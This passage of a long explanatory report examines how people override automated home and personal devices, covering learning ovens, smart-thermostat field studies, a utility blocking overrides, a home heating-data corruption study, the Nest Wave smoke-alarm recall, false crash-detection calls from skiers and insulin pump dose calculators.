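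Overrides can also clash with other automatic instructions. Zaidi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines*, surveyed 197 people who owned or were interested in owning smart-home devices. A routine is a set of commands that runs at a certain time or after a certain event. In one of their examples, a fire alarm unlocks the front door at 8:59 pm and a bedtime routine locks it again at 9:00. The survey presented scenarios with different ways of resolving such conflicts, and none always gave high satisfaction.

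The survey covered conflicts between routines, so it is only indirect evidence about people overruling appliances. It suggests that a fixed rule such as "the latest command wins" will sometimes go wrong. If someone stops the dryer because a jumper is shrinking, a scheduled routine should not restart it ten minutes later. Bosch gives the oven's own controls priority over its phone app, which makes sense because the person at the oven can see the food.

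Most of this evidence concerns what people say they want. Coskun and colleagues asked about imagined appliances, Zaidi and colleagues used written scenarios, and participants in the laboratory living room did not risk spoiling a real meal. None of these studies recorded how often owners overrule an appliance at home, or how often they are right to do so. Connected ovens could log every rejected suggestion, but published override rates for kitchen and laundry appliances are scarce. Better override data exist for smart thermostats. Without such data for ovens, nobody can estimate h and f for oven users with much confidence.

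### Whether a correction should retrain the device

When a cook changes the oven's label from "lasagne" to "gratin", she gives it a labelled photograph that could help it recognise her gratin next time. When she keeps "lasagne" but adds ten minutes, her reason is less clear. She may always like a crisp top, or the dish may have come straight from the fridge that evening. If the oven saves a one-time change as her new preference, it will overcook the next lasagne, and she will have to adjust the time again.

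Amershi and colleagues recommend that systems learn from users' behaviour, but also that they adapt cautiously and show how an action will affect what they do later. A simple model gives an idea of how cautious an oven should be. Suppose one cook in ten always wants extra time, while the other nine add it on one occasion in five for some passing reason. After a single extension, the chance that the cook has a lasting preference is

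0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

It is about 74% after two extensions in a row and about 93% after three. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the passing reasons are unrelated and one person does all the cooking. In a shared kitchen, three extensions may only reflect who cooked that week.

Waiting for a pattern can also make an appliance learn more slowly than some users expect. Of the 11 participants who told Chiang and colleagues how quickly an assistant should learn, nine expected it to learn their habits within a week. A household that makes lasagne once a month would take three months to provide three examples. The oven could instead ask "Only today, or every time?" after the meal, when the cook knows how the food turned out. Some of Chiang's participants preferred to give feedback later, all at once, because repeated requests would annoy them.

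People may also adapt to the device. Chiang's participants proposed adjusting the assistant's settings, repeating a gesture to teach it, or moving two remote controls apart so that the camera could distinguish them. Some tried to repeat what had worked before, and one stared at a light, hoping the assistant would turn it on. Staring comes close to a workaround, and it could mislead a system that learns, since the system would come to associate staring with wanting light.

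Learning from overrides is riskier where the user can be wrong. If most overrides are mistakes, as can happen with an accurate device, learning from all of them will make the device worse. An oven can safely learn how brown someone likes their toast, but it should not learn to undercook chicken because an impatient cook has stopped it early three times. Bosch suggests a core temperature of 80–85 °C for a whole chicken and lets the user set the probe as low as 30 °C. The cook's choice should apply only to that meal, and the oven should suggest the original temperature to the next person.

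Bosch's favourites involve no guessing, because the oven keeps a setting only when the user saves it. A cook whose gratin was identified as lasagne can save her setting under the gratin's own name and select it directly next time. This does not correct the classifier, though, and Bosch's instructions for dish recognition include no step for reporting a wrong identification, so the oven may well make the same mistake if she uses the camera again.

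## What households do when they can override a smart thermostat

Smart thermostats record every adjustment their owners make, so researchers know far more about how people override them than about how people override ovens. The two most detailed field experiments seem to have conflicting results. In California in 2012 and 2013, people with a new smart thermostat overrode it more than once a day, and researchers detected no energy savings. In Ontario in 2019, people let their thermostats keep the house warmer on summer afternoons, seldom overrode them, and ran their air conditioners far less.

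### Setpoints, schedules and holds

A setpoint is the target temperature. The heating runs when the room falls below it, and the air conditioning runs when the room rises above it. A schedule is a list of setpoints with times, such as 68 °F (20 °C) from 6 am and 60 °F (16 °C) from 9 am, when everyone has left. If someone turns the temperature up at 8 pm, most smart thermostats create a temporary hold, which replaces the scheduled setpoint until the next scheduled change. A temporary hold is an override because the schedule resumes by itself. An indefinite hold lasts until the user cancels it, which amounts to switching the schedule off.

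Some thermostats create a schedule from the owner's past adjustments and sometimes a motion sensor. On these thermostats, an override changes the temperature that night and may also change it on later nights. Households in both experiments, however, set their own schedules. The California thermostat learned only how quickly the house warmed and cooled, so that it could time the scheduled changes.

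Overriding a schedule the user set differs from overriding an oven that has misidentified a gratin as a lasagne, because the thermostat has made no error. A person who chose 62 °F on Sunday for Thursday evening, and then finds it too cold, is overriding their own earlier instruction. The override is not obviously wrong unless the household cares more about saving energy than about being warm that evening.

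### A free thermostat that saved no energy

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, studied 1,385 Californian households, recruited in places such as malls and festivals. All owned their homes and had central air conditioning. The experimenters offered half of the households, chosen at random, a free, professionally installed Honeywell smart thermostat with a phone app. The rest kept their old thermostats. About 73% of the homes offered a smart thermostat ended up with one. Meters recorded electricity use every hour and gas use every day for 18 months.

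After adjusting for the homes that never received the thermostat, Brandon and colleagues estimated that it cut electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Engineering estimates for similar homes had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. The simplest estimates of this kind compare a thermostat programmed perfectly to save energy with one left at a constant temperature, and real households may not use their thermostats in either way.

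The gas result clearly contradicts the prediction, but the electricity result is less decisive. Its published standard error implies a 95% range from a saving of about 3.9% to an increase of about 3.7%, which includes the predicted 1.3%. Brandon and colleagues say their fullest model rules out the electricity prediction, but this seems inconsistent with the standard error they report.

To find out why the savings were missing, researchers examined a log of almost four million events from 372 of the homes, covering July 2012 to January 2013. Nearly everyone had programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation. The schedules were frugal, averaging about 79 °F for cooling and 64 °F for heating, compared with the US Department of Energy's recommended 78 °F and 68 °F.

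People overrode the thermostat's schedule about 1.7 times a day, compared with about 3.7 scheduled changes a day. These averages cover only days when the heating or cooling ran. The researchers inferred overrides from the timing of each change because the log had no label for them. Most overrides made the house cooler in summer or warmer in winter, which used more energy than the schedule would have. The phone app made this easy because people could do it from bed.

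The designers had tried to get people to use less energy. The display compared a household's settings with those of similar homes. When someone made a temporary change that used less energy than the schedule, a prompt gave them the option to make it permanent.

Brandon and colleagues argue that user behaviour explains the missing savings. Among the Northern California homes, households that programmed more scheduled changes than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the tenth that programmed the most used 19% less. The tenth that overrode the thermostat most often used about 32% more gas than the control group.

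Brandon and colleagues warn that these comparisons are not causal, because they sorted the homes by what people did after receiving the thermostat. A family in a draughty house may override more often and also burn more gas, whichever thermostat it has. There is a hint of this in the homes without a log, which also used more gas than the control group. Some of them had never received the thermostat, so it can't have raised their gas use.

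Even the households that overrode least did not save a significant amount of gas, which also counts against the idea that overrides alone cancelled the savings. The log shows that people often overrode energy-saving schedules to be more comfortable, but it is still uncertain how much extra energy this used.

### An automatic response to the price of electricity

More than 90% of households in Ontario pay time-of-use prices, which in summer are highest from 11 am to 5 pm on weekdays. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) tested a software feature that responds to these prices automatically in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*. The thermostat manufacturer Ecobee released the feature in 2019 as part of a package called Eco+. It cools the home a little before the price rises, then raises the setpoint during the expensive hours. For example, it can raise a scheduled 72 °F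 to anything from 73 °F to 76 °F.

A slider from 1 to 5, set to 4 by default, controls how far the feature can go. Choosing 1 effectively turns it off. The user can also override the temperature on any afternoon, so the thermostat is an acting device with a veto, in the terms used for other devices.

All the households already owned an Ecobee thermostat. The researchers could not force anyone to use the feature, so they randomly chose which owners would get emails and phone notifications from Ecobee encouraging them to enrol. They analysed 2,133 thermostats with motion sensor data, 1,319 in the encouraged group and 814 in the control group.

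Only 367 of the encouraged households had the feature running. About 80% accepted the Eco+ package, but many did not name their electricity company or say that they paid time-of-use prices, both of which the feature required. Comparing these 367 households with everyone else would be misleading, because people who finish a long set-up process may already be more careful with energy.

Blonz and colleagues therefore compared everyone who received the encouragement with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the feature. In the encouraged group, the compressor, which does the cooling in an air conditioner, ran for 1.73 fewer minutes per peak hour. The encouragement had raised use of the feature by about 24 percentage points over the period, slightly less than the share who eventually activated it, because some took days to do so. If the encouragement affected cooling only through this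 feature, that 24% of households must account for the whole difference:

1.73 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 7.2 minutes per hour

The published estimate, from unrounded figures, is a reduction in compressor running time of 7.28 minutes per peak hour, or about 44 minutes over the six-hour peak. Compressors in the control group ran for an average of 8.25 minutes per peak hour, so the reduction was about 88%.

The exact percentage is uncertain because the standard error implies a range of roughly 5.0 to 9.6 minutes per hour. The calculation also assumes that nothing else in the encouragement changed people's cooling. Eco+ contained four other features, and 701 encouraged households accepted the package without activating the price feature. If the other features reduced cooling in those homes, the calculation wrongly attributes that saving to the price feature. But the reduction was concentrated in the expensive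 hours, which suggests that the price feature caused most of it.

The 88% reduction was from a low starting point, because Ontario's summers are mild and the compressors had been running for only about eight minutes an hour. Raising the setpoint by an average of 1.7 °F (0.9 °C) kept them off for most of the afternoon. Blonz and colleagues estimate that this saved a household C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day, or about C$20 to C$27 over a summer.

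Discomfort was measured as the gap between the indoor temperature and the household's usual setpoint for that hour, counting only hours in which a sensor detected motion. The feature raised this gap by about 0.2 °F on average during the peak. In the third of homes that were occupied most often during the day, the increase was about 0.5 °F. The other two-thirds had no significant increase even though their air conditioners also ran less, so much of the saving evidently came from no longer cooling empty houses.

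Households overrode their thermostats during peak hours on only about 5% of summer days. The rate was above 6% when the outdoor temperature exceeded 80 °F and 2.8% when it stayed below 70 °F. An override cancelled almost all of the feature's change to the setpoint. Even if every override had wiped out a whole day's saving, the total saving would have fallen by only about 5%, or slightly more because people override more often on hot days, when there is more to save.

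Few households switched the feature off. Of the 1,151 enrolled, 100 chose the lowest slider setting during set-up and 76 moved to it later. About 72% ended on the setting they had started with, and 45% of the 318 that changed it moved the slider up, giving the feature more freedom. The records run to January 2020, but the cooling season ended around the end of September, so the evidence that people tolerate the feature in hot weather covers about eight weeks.

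### What leads to an override

Blonz and colleagues also used data from summer 2018, before the price feature existed, to track discomfort and motion in the home in the hours around each override. Discomfort was low for several hours, rose steeply in roughly the last half hour before the override, and fell slowly once the air conditioning came on. Motion jumped just before the override. Some people had apparently been at home while the room slowly warmed, and others had just come back to a warm house.

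The discomfort measure probably exaggerates how suddenly discomfort rose. It is zero when the sensor detects nobody, so it jumps when someone walks into a warm house, even if the temperature has not changed for hours. But the indoor temperature did rise steadily until the override, so warming was part of the cause.

Heating overrides are harder to interpret because people consider more than the temperature. In *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) reviewed 541 studies of home heating ("HVAC" stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning) and noted that residents also draw on memory, expectation, health, cost and social context. A log records only an entry such as "setpoint raised by 3 degrees at 6:40 pm". The person may have been cold or ill, come home early, or disagreed with a partner about the temperature. The thermostat could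 also be in a sunny hallway where its sensor reads too high, the only one of these cases in which the device has measured the room wrongly.

Some overrides in the California log don't indicate dissatisfaction with the schedule. A small number of households scheduled a morning setpoint of about 55 °F, which in effect turned the heating off, and used the override to turn it back on whenever they got home. This suits people who leave at a fixed time and return at a variable one, and it may use less energy than a schedule that heats the house from 5 pm regardless. It would be a mistake to count these overrides as failures of the schedule, either in a study or in a thermostat's learning algorithm.

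Logs also omit some disagreements. In their review, Korus-Du and colleagues point out that residents manage their comfort with clothing, windows and choice of rooms as well as the thermostat. Someone who puts on a jumper because the app is confusing leaves no record of disagreeing with the setpoint. Korus-Du and colleagues name "automation versus agency" as one of four tensions in the field, and warn that automated control can be hard to correct when sensor readings or the system's inferred preferences do not match what residents feel.

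### Why the results differ

The two experiments asked different questions, so both results can be true.

| | California | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | 2012–2013 | Summer 2019 |
| Comparison | A smart thermostat against the household's old one | A smart thermostat with and without encouragement to use a new feature |
| What the researchers measured | All the home's electricity and gas | Air conditioner running time |
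| Electricity price | For most homes, depended on total use | Highest on weekday afternoons |
| Source of the saving | The user's own schedule | An automatic change of 1–4 °F to that schedule |
| Overrides | About 1.7 a day | On about 5% of summer days |

The override rates are even less comparable than they look. Brandon and colleagues counted heating and cooling overrides at any hour, while Blonz and colleagues counted only those between 11 am and 5 pm on days when no hold was in force at 10 am. Before the experiment, the Ontario thermostats were already on hold for about 20 minutes of an average daytime hour, so the 5% figure greatly understates how much their owners departed from their schedules.

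Even so, the Ontario households accepted the automatic changes, and several differences could explain why. They had a newer device and had used it for at least a year. Their electricity also cost more during the hours when the feature reduced their use, whereas most of the California households had no financial reason to use less at a particular time. The feature usually changed the temperature by a degree or two, while a household's own schedule might let the house get much colder. Users could also limit the changes in advance with the slider, so they had less need to override them later.

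The default probably mattered too. The average slider setting remained just below Ecobee's default of 4. In Ontario, a household that did nothing after set-up saved energy, but in California people had to keep accepting the temperatures they had scheduled to save energy. Blonz and colleagues reasonably cite the occasional overrides as evidence that inertia does not explain everything, but randomly assigning defaults would be a better test.

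Neither experiment changed these factors one at a time, so the evidence can't show how much each contributed. The California data offer weak evidence that timing and incentives matter. On 18 days when the electricity company asked customers to conserve power, the smart thermostat reduced electricity use by 4.2% between 2 pm and 7 pm, but people appear to have undone part of this saving before the period ended. Alerts from the grid operator had no significant effect.

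### When the electricity company blocks the override

Electricity companies also change customers' setpoints remotely to prevent shortages. In August 2022, according to local news reports at the time, Xcel Energy blocked overrides for several hours for about 22,000 customers in Colorado during hot weather. The customers had joined a voluntary programme that let the company raise their setpoints when demand was high, in return for bill credits. They could normally override the change, but this time the company had declared an energy emergency.

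The block stopped users from overriding a thermostat that acts on its own. The justification was the effect on other people, since each household that overrides gets a cooler room while everyone on the grid shares the risk of a power cut. A test that compares harms and benefits only within one home leaves out that shared risk. Designs like this are usually excused on the grounds that the user has no time to decide, which was not the case here.

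Blonz and colleagues estimate that 24,000 thermostats running the price feature would reduce Ontario's demand by 8 to 11 megawatts between 4 pm and 5 pm on an average summer day, about a quarter of the capacity of a small power plant built for peak demand. If 6% of those households overrode, the reduction would shrink by around half a megawatt. In an emergency, the weather is likely to be hotter and the change to the thermostat setting larger, so more people would override, and the company needs a reduction it can rely on. The Ontario figures suggest that a company should measure its override rate before it removes the option to override, though they can't settle what Xcel should have done.

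A block on overrides also applies equally to people who would merely like a cooler room and people whose health is at risk from the heat. The company could instead allow overrides but withhold part of the credit from customers who use them, or let cooling resume above a fixed indoor temperature. Customers who are locked out may well leave the programme, and the company would then lose their help on every later hot day. A right to override on ordinary days may not apply in emergencies, so a programme's emergency terms are worth reading before joining.

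### Ten homes with a corrupted heating AI

The devices in the thermostat experiments worked as intended. *Doing cybersecurity at home* (Vasalou, Benton and colleagues, 2025) studied what residents do when a device does not. In early 2023, the researchers installed a smart radiator valve in one room of each of ten English homes, with 18 participants in total. An app called Squid controlled the valve using a simple machine-learning model. After three weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly attacked the system in each home six times over a month.

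Squid learned how each household balanced warmth against cost. Whenever someone changed the temperature, the model recorded the new setting together with the current electricity price, and it fitted a straight line through these points:

target temperature = preferred temperature if energy were free − price sensitivity × price

In an invented example, a household would choose 22 °C if energy were free and lowers its target by 0.1 °C for each penny in the unit price. At 30p per unit, its target is 19 °C.

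The researchers used three kinds of attack, each of them twice per home.

| What the researchers corrupted | How long it lasted | How often households noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Added false, very low temperature choices | Until the user reset the model | Every time |
| Did the same, but deleted the false entries from the log | Until the user reset the model | All but once |
| Fed the model false electricity prices | Five hours | 8 times out of 20 |

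Households noticed the first two attacks from several signs. The app's log listed temperatures that nobody had chosen, a gauge moved into a red zone, and the valve buzzed more often than usual. Seven participants noticed that the room was cold, a sign that did not depend on the corrupted software.

The false prices were harder to detect. The gauge remained normal, and the effect ended after five hours, so a household that was out could miss it. Two participants noticed the low temperatures but thought they were normal, because the app displayed the false high price and Squid was supposed to lower the heating when prices were high. An explanation based on the same data as the decision can make a fault look reasonable, and only an outside source, such as the supplier's price list, would reveal it.

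These detection rates are almost certainly higher than they would be in everyday use. Vasalou and colleagues trained the participants with a live demonstration of the first attack and offered them £10 for each attack they diagnosed. Fifteen of the 18 actively looked for attacks, often by checking the app every day. Few people inspect their heating that closely, and someone who isn't expecting an attack may blame a cold room on the boiler or the weather.

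Because they expected attacks, half the households reported one or two that had not happened. They then used a separate troubleshooting app, which asked four or five questions about what the heating app, Squid, was displaying, and correctly concluded that nothing was wrong. The researchers kept the troubleshooting app separate because an attacker who controlled Squid could also have corrupted any advice Squid gave.

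An ordinary override would have done little against the first attack. The researchers added two false entries a minute for 20 minutes, so a resident who turned the temperature up once would have added one genuine entry to about forty false ones. The room might have warmed for a while, but the model would have kept setting the temperature too low. The remedy was to reset the model, which also erased what it had learned correctly, and retrain it.

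Resetting was the wrong response to false prices because it would have discarded good data and left the bad prices in place. Residents needed to switch to manual control until the prices were correct again. A learning thermostat could make both repairs easier by letting the user delete one day's entries or ignore one source of data without losing the rest.

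## Smoke alarms and crash detectors that the user can silence

A household that wrongly overrides its thermostat loses some comfort or money. Silencing a smoke alarm during a fire can lead to deaths, and failing to cancel a phone's automatic emergency call can send rescuers to someone who doesn't need them. Both devices need an override because harmless events, such as burnt toast or a fall in soft snow, can set them off.

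### A smoke alarm that responded to a wave

Nest Labs, a Californian company that Google bought in 2014, began selling the Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, in November 2013. Owners could silence it by pressing a button or by standing nearby and waving an arm, a feature called Nest Wave. *Nest labs stops selling high-tech smoke detector* (2014), a *New York Times* story carried by The Tech, explains the appeal. Burnt toast sets off conventional alarms, and residents fetch ladders to take them down or wave towels to silence them. Waving a towel is a workaround that clears smoke from the sensor, while Nest Wave made a similar movement an override by treating it as an instruction to the alarm.

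Google's July 2014 patent application, by Matsuoka, Minich and colleagues, describes how an alarm can detect a gesture. An infrared motion sensor with a wide view responds to warm moving objects, and its signal rises and falls with each swing of an arm. Ultrasonic sensors with narrower beams emit inaudible sound and time its echoes. The device compares the echoes with a record of the empty room to determine whether someone is standing in the beam. It silences the alarm when it detects both a wave-like movement and a person in the beam. Fixed thresholds are enough for this, so it does not require AI. The application covers several variants, and the product may have worked slightly differently.

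Using both sensors helps the device ignore someone walking across the far side of the room, but neither sensor can detect intent. Someone who runs beneath the alarm, lifts a child or flaps at the smoke could plausibly produce both signals. In laboratory tests, Nest found that its algorithm could mistake such movements for a wave and delay the alarm, even though nobody had chosen to override it. People are especially likely to rush about near an alarm during a fire.

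The patent application also covers a wave made before the full alarm sounds, which would let a cook prevent a nuisance alarm. But a person who hurried around the room after an early warning might accidentally cancel the siren before it started.

Nest disabled the feature on 3 April 2014 and stopped selling the alarm. On 21 May, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 440,000 units. Its notice, *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), states that activity near the alarm can prevent it from sounding immediately in a fire. Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or property damage.

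Nest fixed the problem with a software update that turned Nest Wave off, so owners did not have to return their alarms. Alarms connected to the internet and linked to a Nest account installed the update automatically. Nest had shipped the alarms with the feature on, so those that had never been connected remained affected until their owners connected them. Nest also offered refunds. According to ACHR News' *April 4, 2014* (2014), the company sent its letter about the problem to registered owners, so owners who had never connected their alarms were probably the hardest to reach.

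Sales of the Nest Protect resumed in June 2014 without the wave feature. Google's *Nest Protect technical specifications* list the first generation's ultrasonic sensor as "Inactive", and the second generation has none. According to SlashGear's *Here's Why Google Is Discontinuing Two Fan-Favorite Smart Home Devices In 2025*, Google discontinued the Nest Protect in 2025 and now recommends a First Alert alarm. Second-generation units last ten years from manufacture, so some will probably stay in use into the 2030s.

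### Nuisance alarms and missing batteries

Removing the wave gesture prevented one kind of unwanted silencing but also made nuisance alarms harder to stop. A nuisance alarm counts as a false alarm because the smoke, though real, is not dangerous. Residents who get too many may disable the device by taking out the battery.

In a 2021 report for the National Fire Protection Association, a US standards body, Marty Ahrens examined home fires from 2014 to 2018. Among alarms that failed to sound in fires large enough to set them off, about four in ten had missing or disconnected batteries. This figure includes batteries that residents removed for reasons other than nuisance alarms.

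A hush button is a safer way to stop the noise than removing the battery, because no one has to remember to put the battery back. The button typically silences the alarm for four to ten minutes, and the alarm sounds again if the smoke persists.

The time limit on hushing an alarm matters a great deal. Suppose toast sets off an alarm once a month. Hushing it for ten minutes each time reduces the home's protection for two hours a year, while taking the battery out once and forgetting it for 30 days leaves the home unprotected for 720 hours. The hushed minutes are riskier than average because something is already smoking. But even if a dangerous fire were 100 times as likely in those minutes, the two hours would carry only as much risk as 200 ordinary hours, well below the 720 hours without a battery. Someone is also usually awake and nearby while the alarm is hushed.

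The hush feature also has a smoke limit. Google cites codes and standards under which nobody can silence an alarm once smoke exceeds 4% obscuration, the share of a light beam that smoke blocks over a set distance (one foot in US standards). A resident who believes the smoke is harmless, because it comes from a toaster for example, can silence the alarm below this limit but not above it.

UL 217, the US product standard for smoke alarms, also includes a test meant to reduce the need for an override. In this test, added in the eighth edition, hamburgers broil near the alarm, which must not sound before the smoke reaches 1.5% obscuration per foot. The same edition requires alarms to detect burning and smouldering polyurethane foam, the material in many sofas. A manufacturer therefore has to make the alarm better at distinguishing cooking smoke from a fire, rather than just raise its threshold.

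The second-generation Nest Protect, which complies with that edition, detects smoke with blue and infrared light. Small smoke particles scatter blue light much more strongly than infrared, while larger particles scatter the two more evenly, so comparing them helps identify the kind of smoke. Nest's *Split Spectrum Sensor White Paper* reports that this helped distinguish fires from nuisance smoke, although the tests were Nest's own. At low smoke levels, the alarm also gives a spoken "Heads-Up" warning before any siren sounds, so residents can silence it more calmly.

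The later ways to silence the Nest Protect require a more deliberate action than a wave. Google's *Silence Nest Protect* tells owners to press the button or use a phone within a few feet of the alarm that detected the problem. On the phone, they hold a button for about two seconds. The short range forces people to go to the room where they can check for a fire, and it prevents someone who is out from silencing an alarm for a family asleep at home.

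Google says residents cannot silence its smoke alarms when dust, steam or a malfunction causes a false alarm, until they fix the problem. Someone woken at night may well remove the batteries instead, which Google's user guide warns against because it disables the alarm.

Rules for silencing carbon monoxide alarms should be stricter than those for smoke alarms because people cannot see or smell the gas. A resident who feels well has little evidence that the alarm is wrong. According to Google's help page, owners can silence a carbon monoxide alarm three times from the app and then continue with the button, but the page also says the button stops working above a legal limit. An owner reading this in an emergency would have trouble telling which instruction applies, and should get into fresh air first.

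### A phone that calls for help unless the user cancels

Apple introduced Crash Detection in 2022 on the iPhone 14 and its newest watches at the time, where it is on by default. The Colorado Sun lists the sensors as an accelerometer, a gyroscope, GPS, a barometer and a microphone. They can register a sudden stop, a rotation, a change in speed, a change in air pressure when airbags inflate, and a loud noise. Apple developed the algorithm with data from crash laboratories, real crashes and ordinary driving. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell how much the algorithm relies on machine learning and how much on fixed rules.

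When the crash detector detects a severe crash, it sounds an alarm and starts a 20-second countdown. Unless the user cancels, it then calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with the location. This design suits an unconscious driver, who cannot press a button, but the device also makes the call when someone has not noticed the countdown.

In the winter of 2022 to 2023, skiers' phones and watches made many automatic calls to dispatch centres in the Colorado mountains. Skiers often do not notice the alarm that sounds before such a call. A tumble can resemble a collision, but some calls came from people who had not fallen. Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) quotes a local explanation for these calls: the algorithm classifies the chairlift and the run downhill as a car journey, and the skier's abrupt stop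 at the bottom as a crash.

Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* reports that Summit County, which has four ski areas, recorded the calls month by month.

| Month | Automatic crash notifications to Summit County |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | 111 |
| December 2022 | 338 |
| January 2023 | 524 |
| Total | 973 |

These totals probably include some calls from the older fall detection on Apple's watches, because the centre's director described messages about both falls and crashes. They also do not separate real emergencies from false calls. The Colorado Sun reports that skiers' devices made 71 calls to the centre over one December weekend, none of which involved an emergency. That result is still statistically compatible with a true emergency rate of up to about 4%.

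The countdown failed because skiers had their phones deep in their pockets, and many did not know that the feature existed or that they could cancel a call. Some never answered when dispatchers called back. In Summit County, a deputy then contacted the ski patrol, who went to the coordinates and looked for an injured person.

A lack of response to a crash alert can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of badly injured people fail to respond within the countdown. If only one in ten unhurt drivers misses the alert, a lack of response is five times as common among the injured, so it is useful evidence of a crash. But if nine in ten unhurt skiers miss the alert, a lack of response is more common among the unhurt, so it is a poor reason to call for help.

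Apple changed the software several times, including refinements in iOS 16.2, according to AppleInsider, and more "optimizations" in iOS 16.3.1 in February 2023, which Apple's release notes list without details. Summit County's sheriff said Apple had told him in the autumn that an update would reduce the calls, but he had seen no change. More people may have been skiing with new phones, so the January rise does not prove that the refinements failed. An Apple representative also visited Summit County's dispatch centre to watch the calls come in, according to Eastman.

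Livermore Fire District says in an undated notice that emergency centres across the US have seen more false calls and that Apple is still refining the algorithm. There are few public counts of false and genuine calls from 2025 or 2026, so it is uncertain how well the changes worked.

### Why most calls can be false

The base-rate problem is acute on a ski slope, where severe accidents are very rare compared with ordinary falls and stops. In a hypothetical example, ten people have an accident serious enough to justify an automatic call over a million days of skiing. The detector catches nine of them, but it also triggers falsely on one in every thousand days without such an accident.

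The detector is right on 99.9% of the accident-free days, but those days produce about 1,000 false triggers. If nobody cancels, the dispatch centre gets about 1,009 calls, of which nine (0.9%) are genuine. For half of the calls to be genuine, the detector would have to trigger falsely no more than about once in every 111,000 accident-free days.

A countdown that people notice would help. The share of genuine calls is

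b·s ÷ [b·s + (1 − b)·a·u]

where b is the chance of a serious accident on a given day, s is the share of such accidents detected, a is the rate of false triggers, and u is the share of false triggers that nobody cancels. The formula assumes that injured people never cancel. With b = 0.00001, s = 0.9 and a = 0.001, reducing u from 1 to 0.1 raises the genuine share from 0.9% to about 8%. The number of false calls falls by 90%, but dispatchers still receive about eleven false calls for each genuine one.

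A phone's crash detector can work much better in a car than elsewhere, because fewer harmless events there resemble a crash and the driver is more likely to hear the alert. Between 18 September and 9 October 2022, a dispatch centre in Ohio received 12 calls from the iPhones of people riding a roller coaster, according to *WCPO* (2022). Road tests alone would not show how often such rides trigger the detector.

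### Unwanted silence and unwanted calls

If a movement accidentally silences a smoke alarm for ten minutes during a fire, a sleeping household may lose its chance to escape. An unneeded alarm only disturbs their sleep or interrupts dinner. This difference justifies requiring a deliberate action to silence the alarm and restoring full protection automatically, provided that nuisance alarms do not become so frequent that residents remove the battery.

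Unwanted calls mostly burden people other than the user. In the invented ski example, dispatchers handle about 111 false calls for every genuine one. At ten minutes per call, that is about 18.5 hours of work for each serious accident reported. If companions or passers-by would have reported nine in ten of these accidents anyway, it is about 185 hours for each accident that only the device reported. Saving a life could still justify that work, but the calculation leaves out delays to other emergencies.

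Delays from false crash alerts matter most in small dispatch centres. Cook County, Minnesota, has only one dispatcher working at a time, and its sheriff estimated that false calls had taken up nearly 30 hours, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. The Colorado Sun notes that centres take emergency calls in the order they arrive, so a false call from a skier's phone can hold up a caller with a real emergency.

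Dispatchers can also become less responsive, as owners of over-sensitive alarms do. Summit County's director said the calls were desensitizing her staff, although they still investigated every one. Grand County's dispatchers often screened the calls without ringing back unless something else suggested trouble, in effect overriding the phone on the skier's behalf. This saves time if they can recognize a harmless call, but a mistake could leave an injured skier without help.

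Dispatchers and resorts disagreed over whether skiers should switch the feature off. Some resorts put up signs asking skiers to do so or to update their software, according to Android Authority. A supervisor in Summit County, Utah, wanted skiers to leave it on because somebody could hit a tree and lie unconscious out of sight. Her centre received only three to five of these calls a day, so they took up less of its staff's time than at the busier centres in Colorado.

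A temporary setting could satisfy both sides better than turning crash detection off permanently. The phone could suspend crash calls at a ski resort and restore them when the owner leaves, or it could alert the ski patrol first. It could also extend the countdown and repeat it through headphones or a watch, although a longer wait would delay help for an injured owner.

The setting The Colorado Sun describes is an ordinary switch in the phone's emergency menu. A skier who turns it off and forgets to turn it back on will have no crash detection on the drive home. That matters because the genuine emergency that Vail's dispatchers described that December was a car crash, which two iPhones reported at the same moment.

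## Insulin pumps and glucose sensors that can be wrong

An insulin pump recommends or delivers a drug all day, whereas smoke alarms and crash detectors seldom activate. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the rest of the body, because their immune system has destroyed the cells that make it. Too little insulin lets glucose build up in the blood, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and a severe shortage can kill within days. Too much insulin usually becomes dangerous sooner, because glucose falls and the person may shake, become confused or lose consciousness within an hour or two.

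An insulin pump infuses rapid-acting insulin under the skin at a site the user changes about every three days, according to *An Overview of Insulin Pumps and Glucose Sensors for the Generalist*. It supplies a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and high glucose. A glucose sensor is a thin filament under the skin that estimates blood glucose from the fluid around the cells and sends a reading every few minutes. The older blood meter, which tests a drop of blood from a finger prick on a strip, is now used mainly to check the sensor.

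### How a pump calculates a dose

Most pumps calculate the dose for a meal with the same basic rule:

dose = carbohydrates ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − active insulin

The carbohydrate ratio is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is how far one unit lowers glucose. Active insulin is the insulin remaining in the body from earlier doses, and subtracting it prevents doses from accumulating. The user enters the carbohydrates, a meter or sensor supplies the glucose reading, and the other numbers are mostly settings. *LSTMs and Deep Residual Networks for Carbohydrate and Bolus Recommendations*, which develops neural networks for the same task, describes the calculator in Medtronic's pumps. The calculator is advisory because it displays a recommendation that the user accepts or overrides. It follows a fixed rule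 rather than using AI.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not dosing advice. A woman is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrates. Her carbohydrate ratio is 10 g per unit of insulin, and her correction factor is 45 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre of blood) per unit. Her glucose is 200 mg/dL, her target is 110, and 1 unit of insulin is still active. The calculator adds 6 units for the food and 2 for the high glucose, subtracts the 1 still active, and recommends 7 units.

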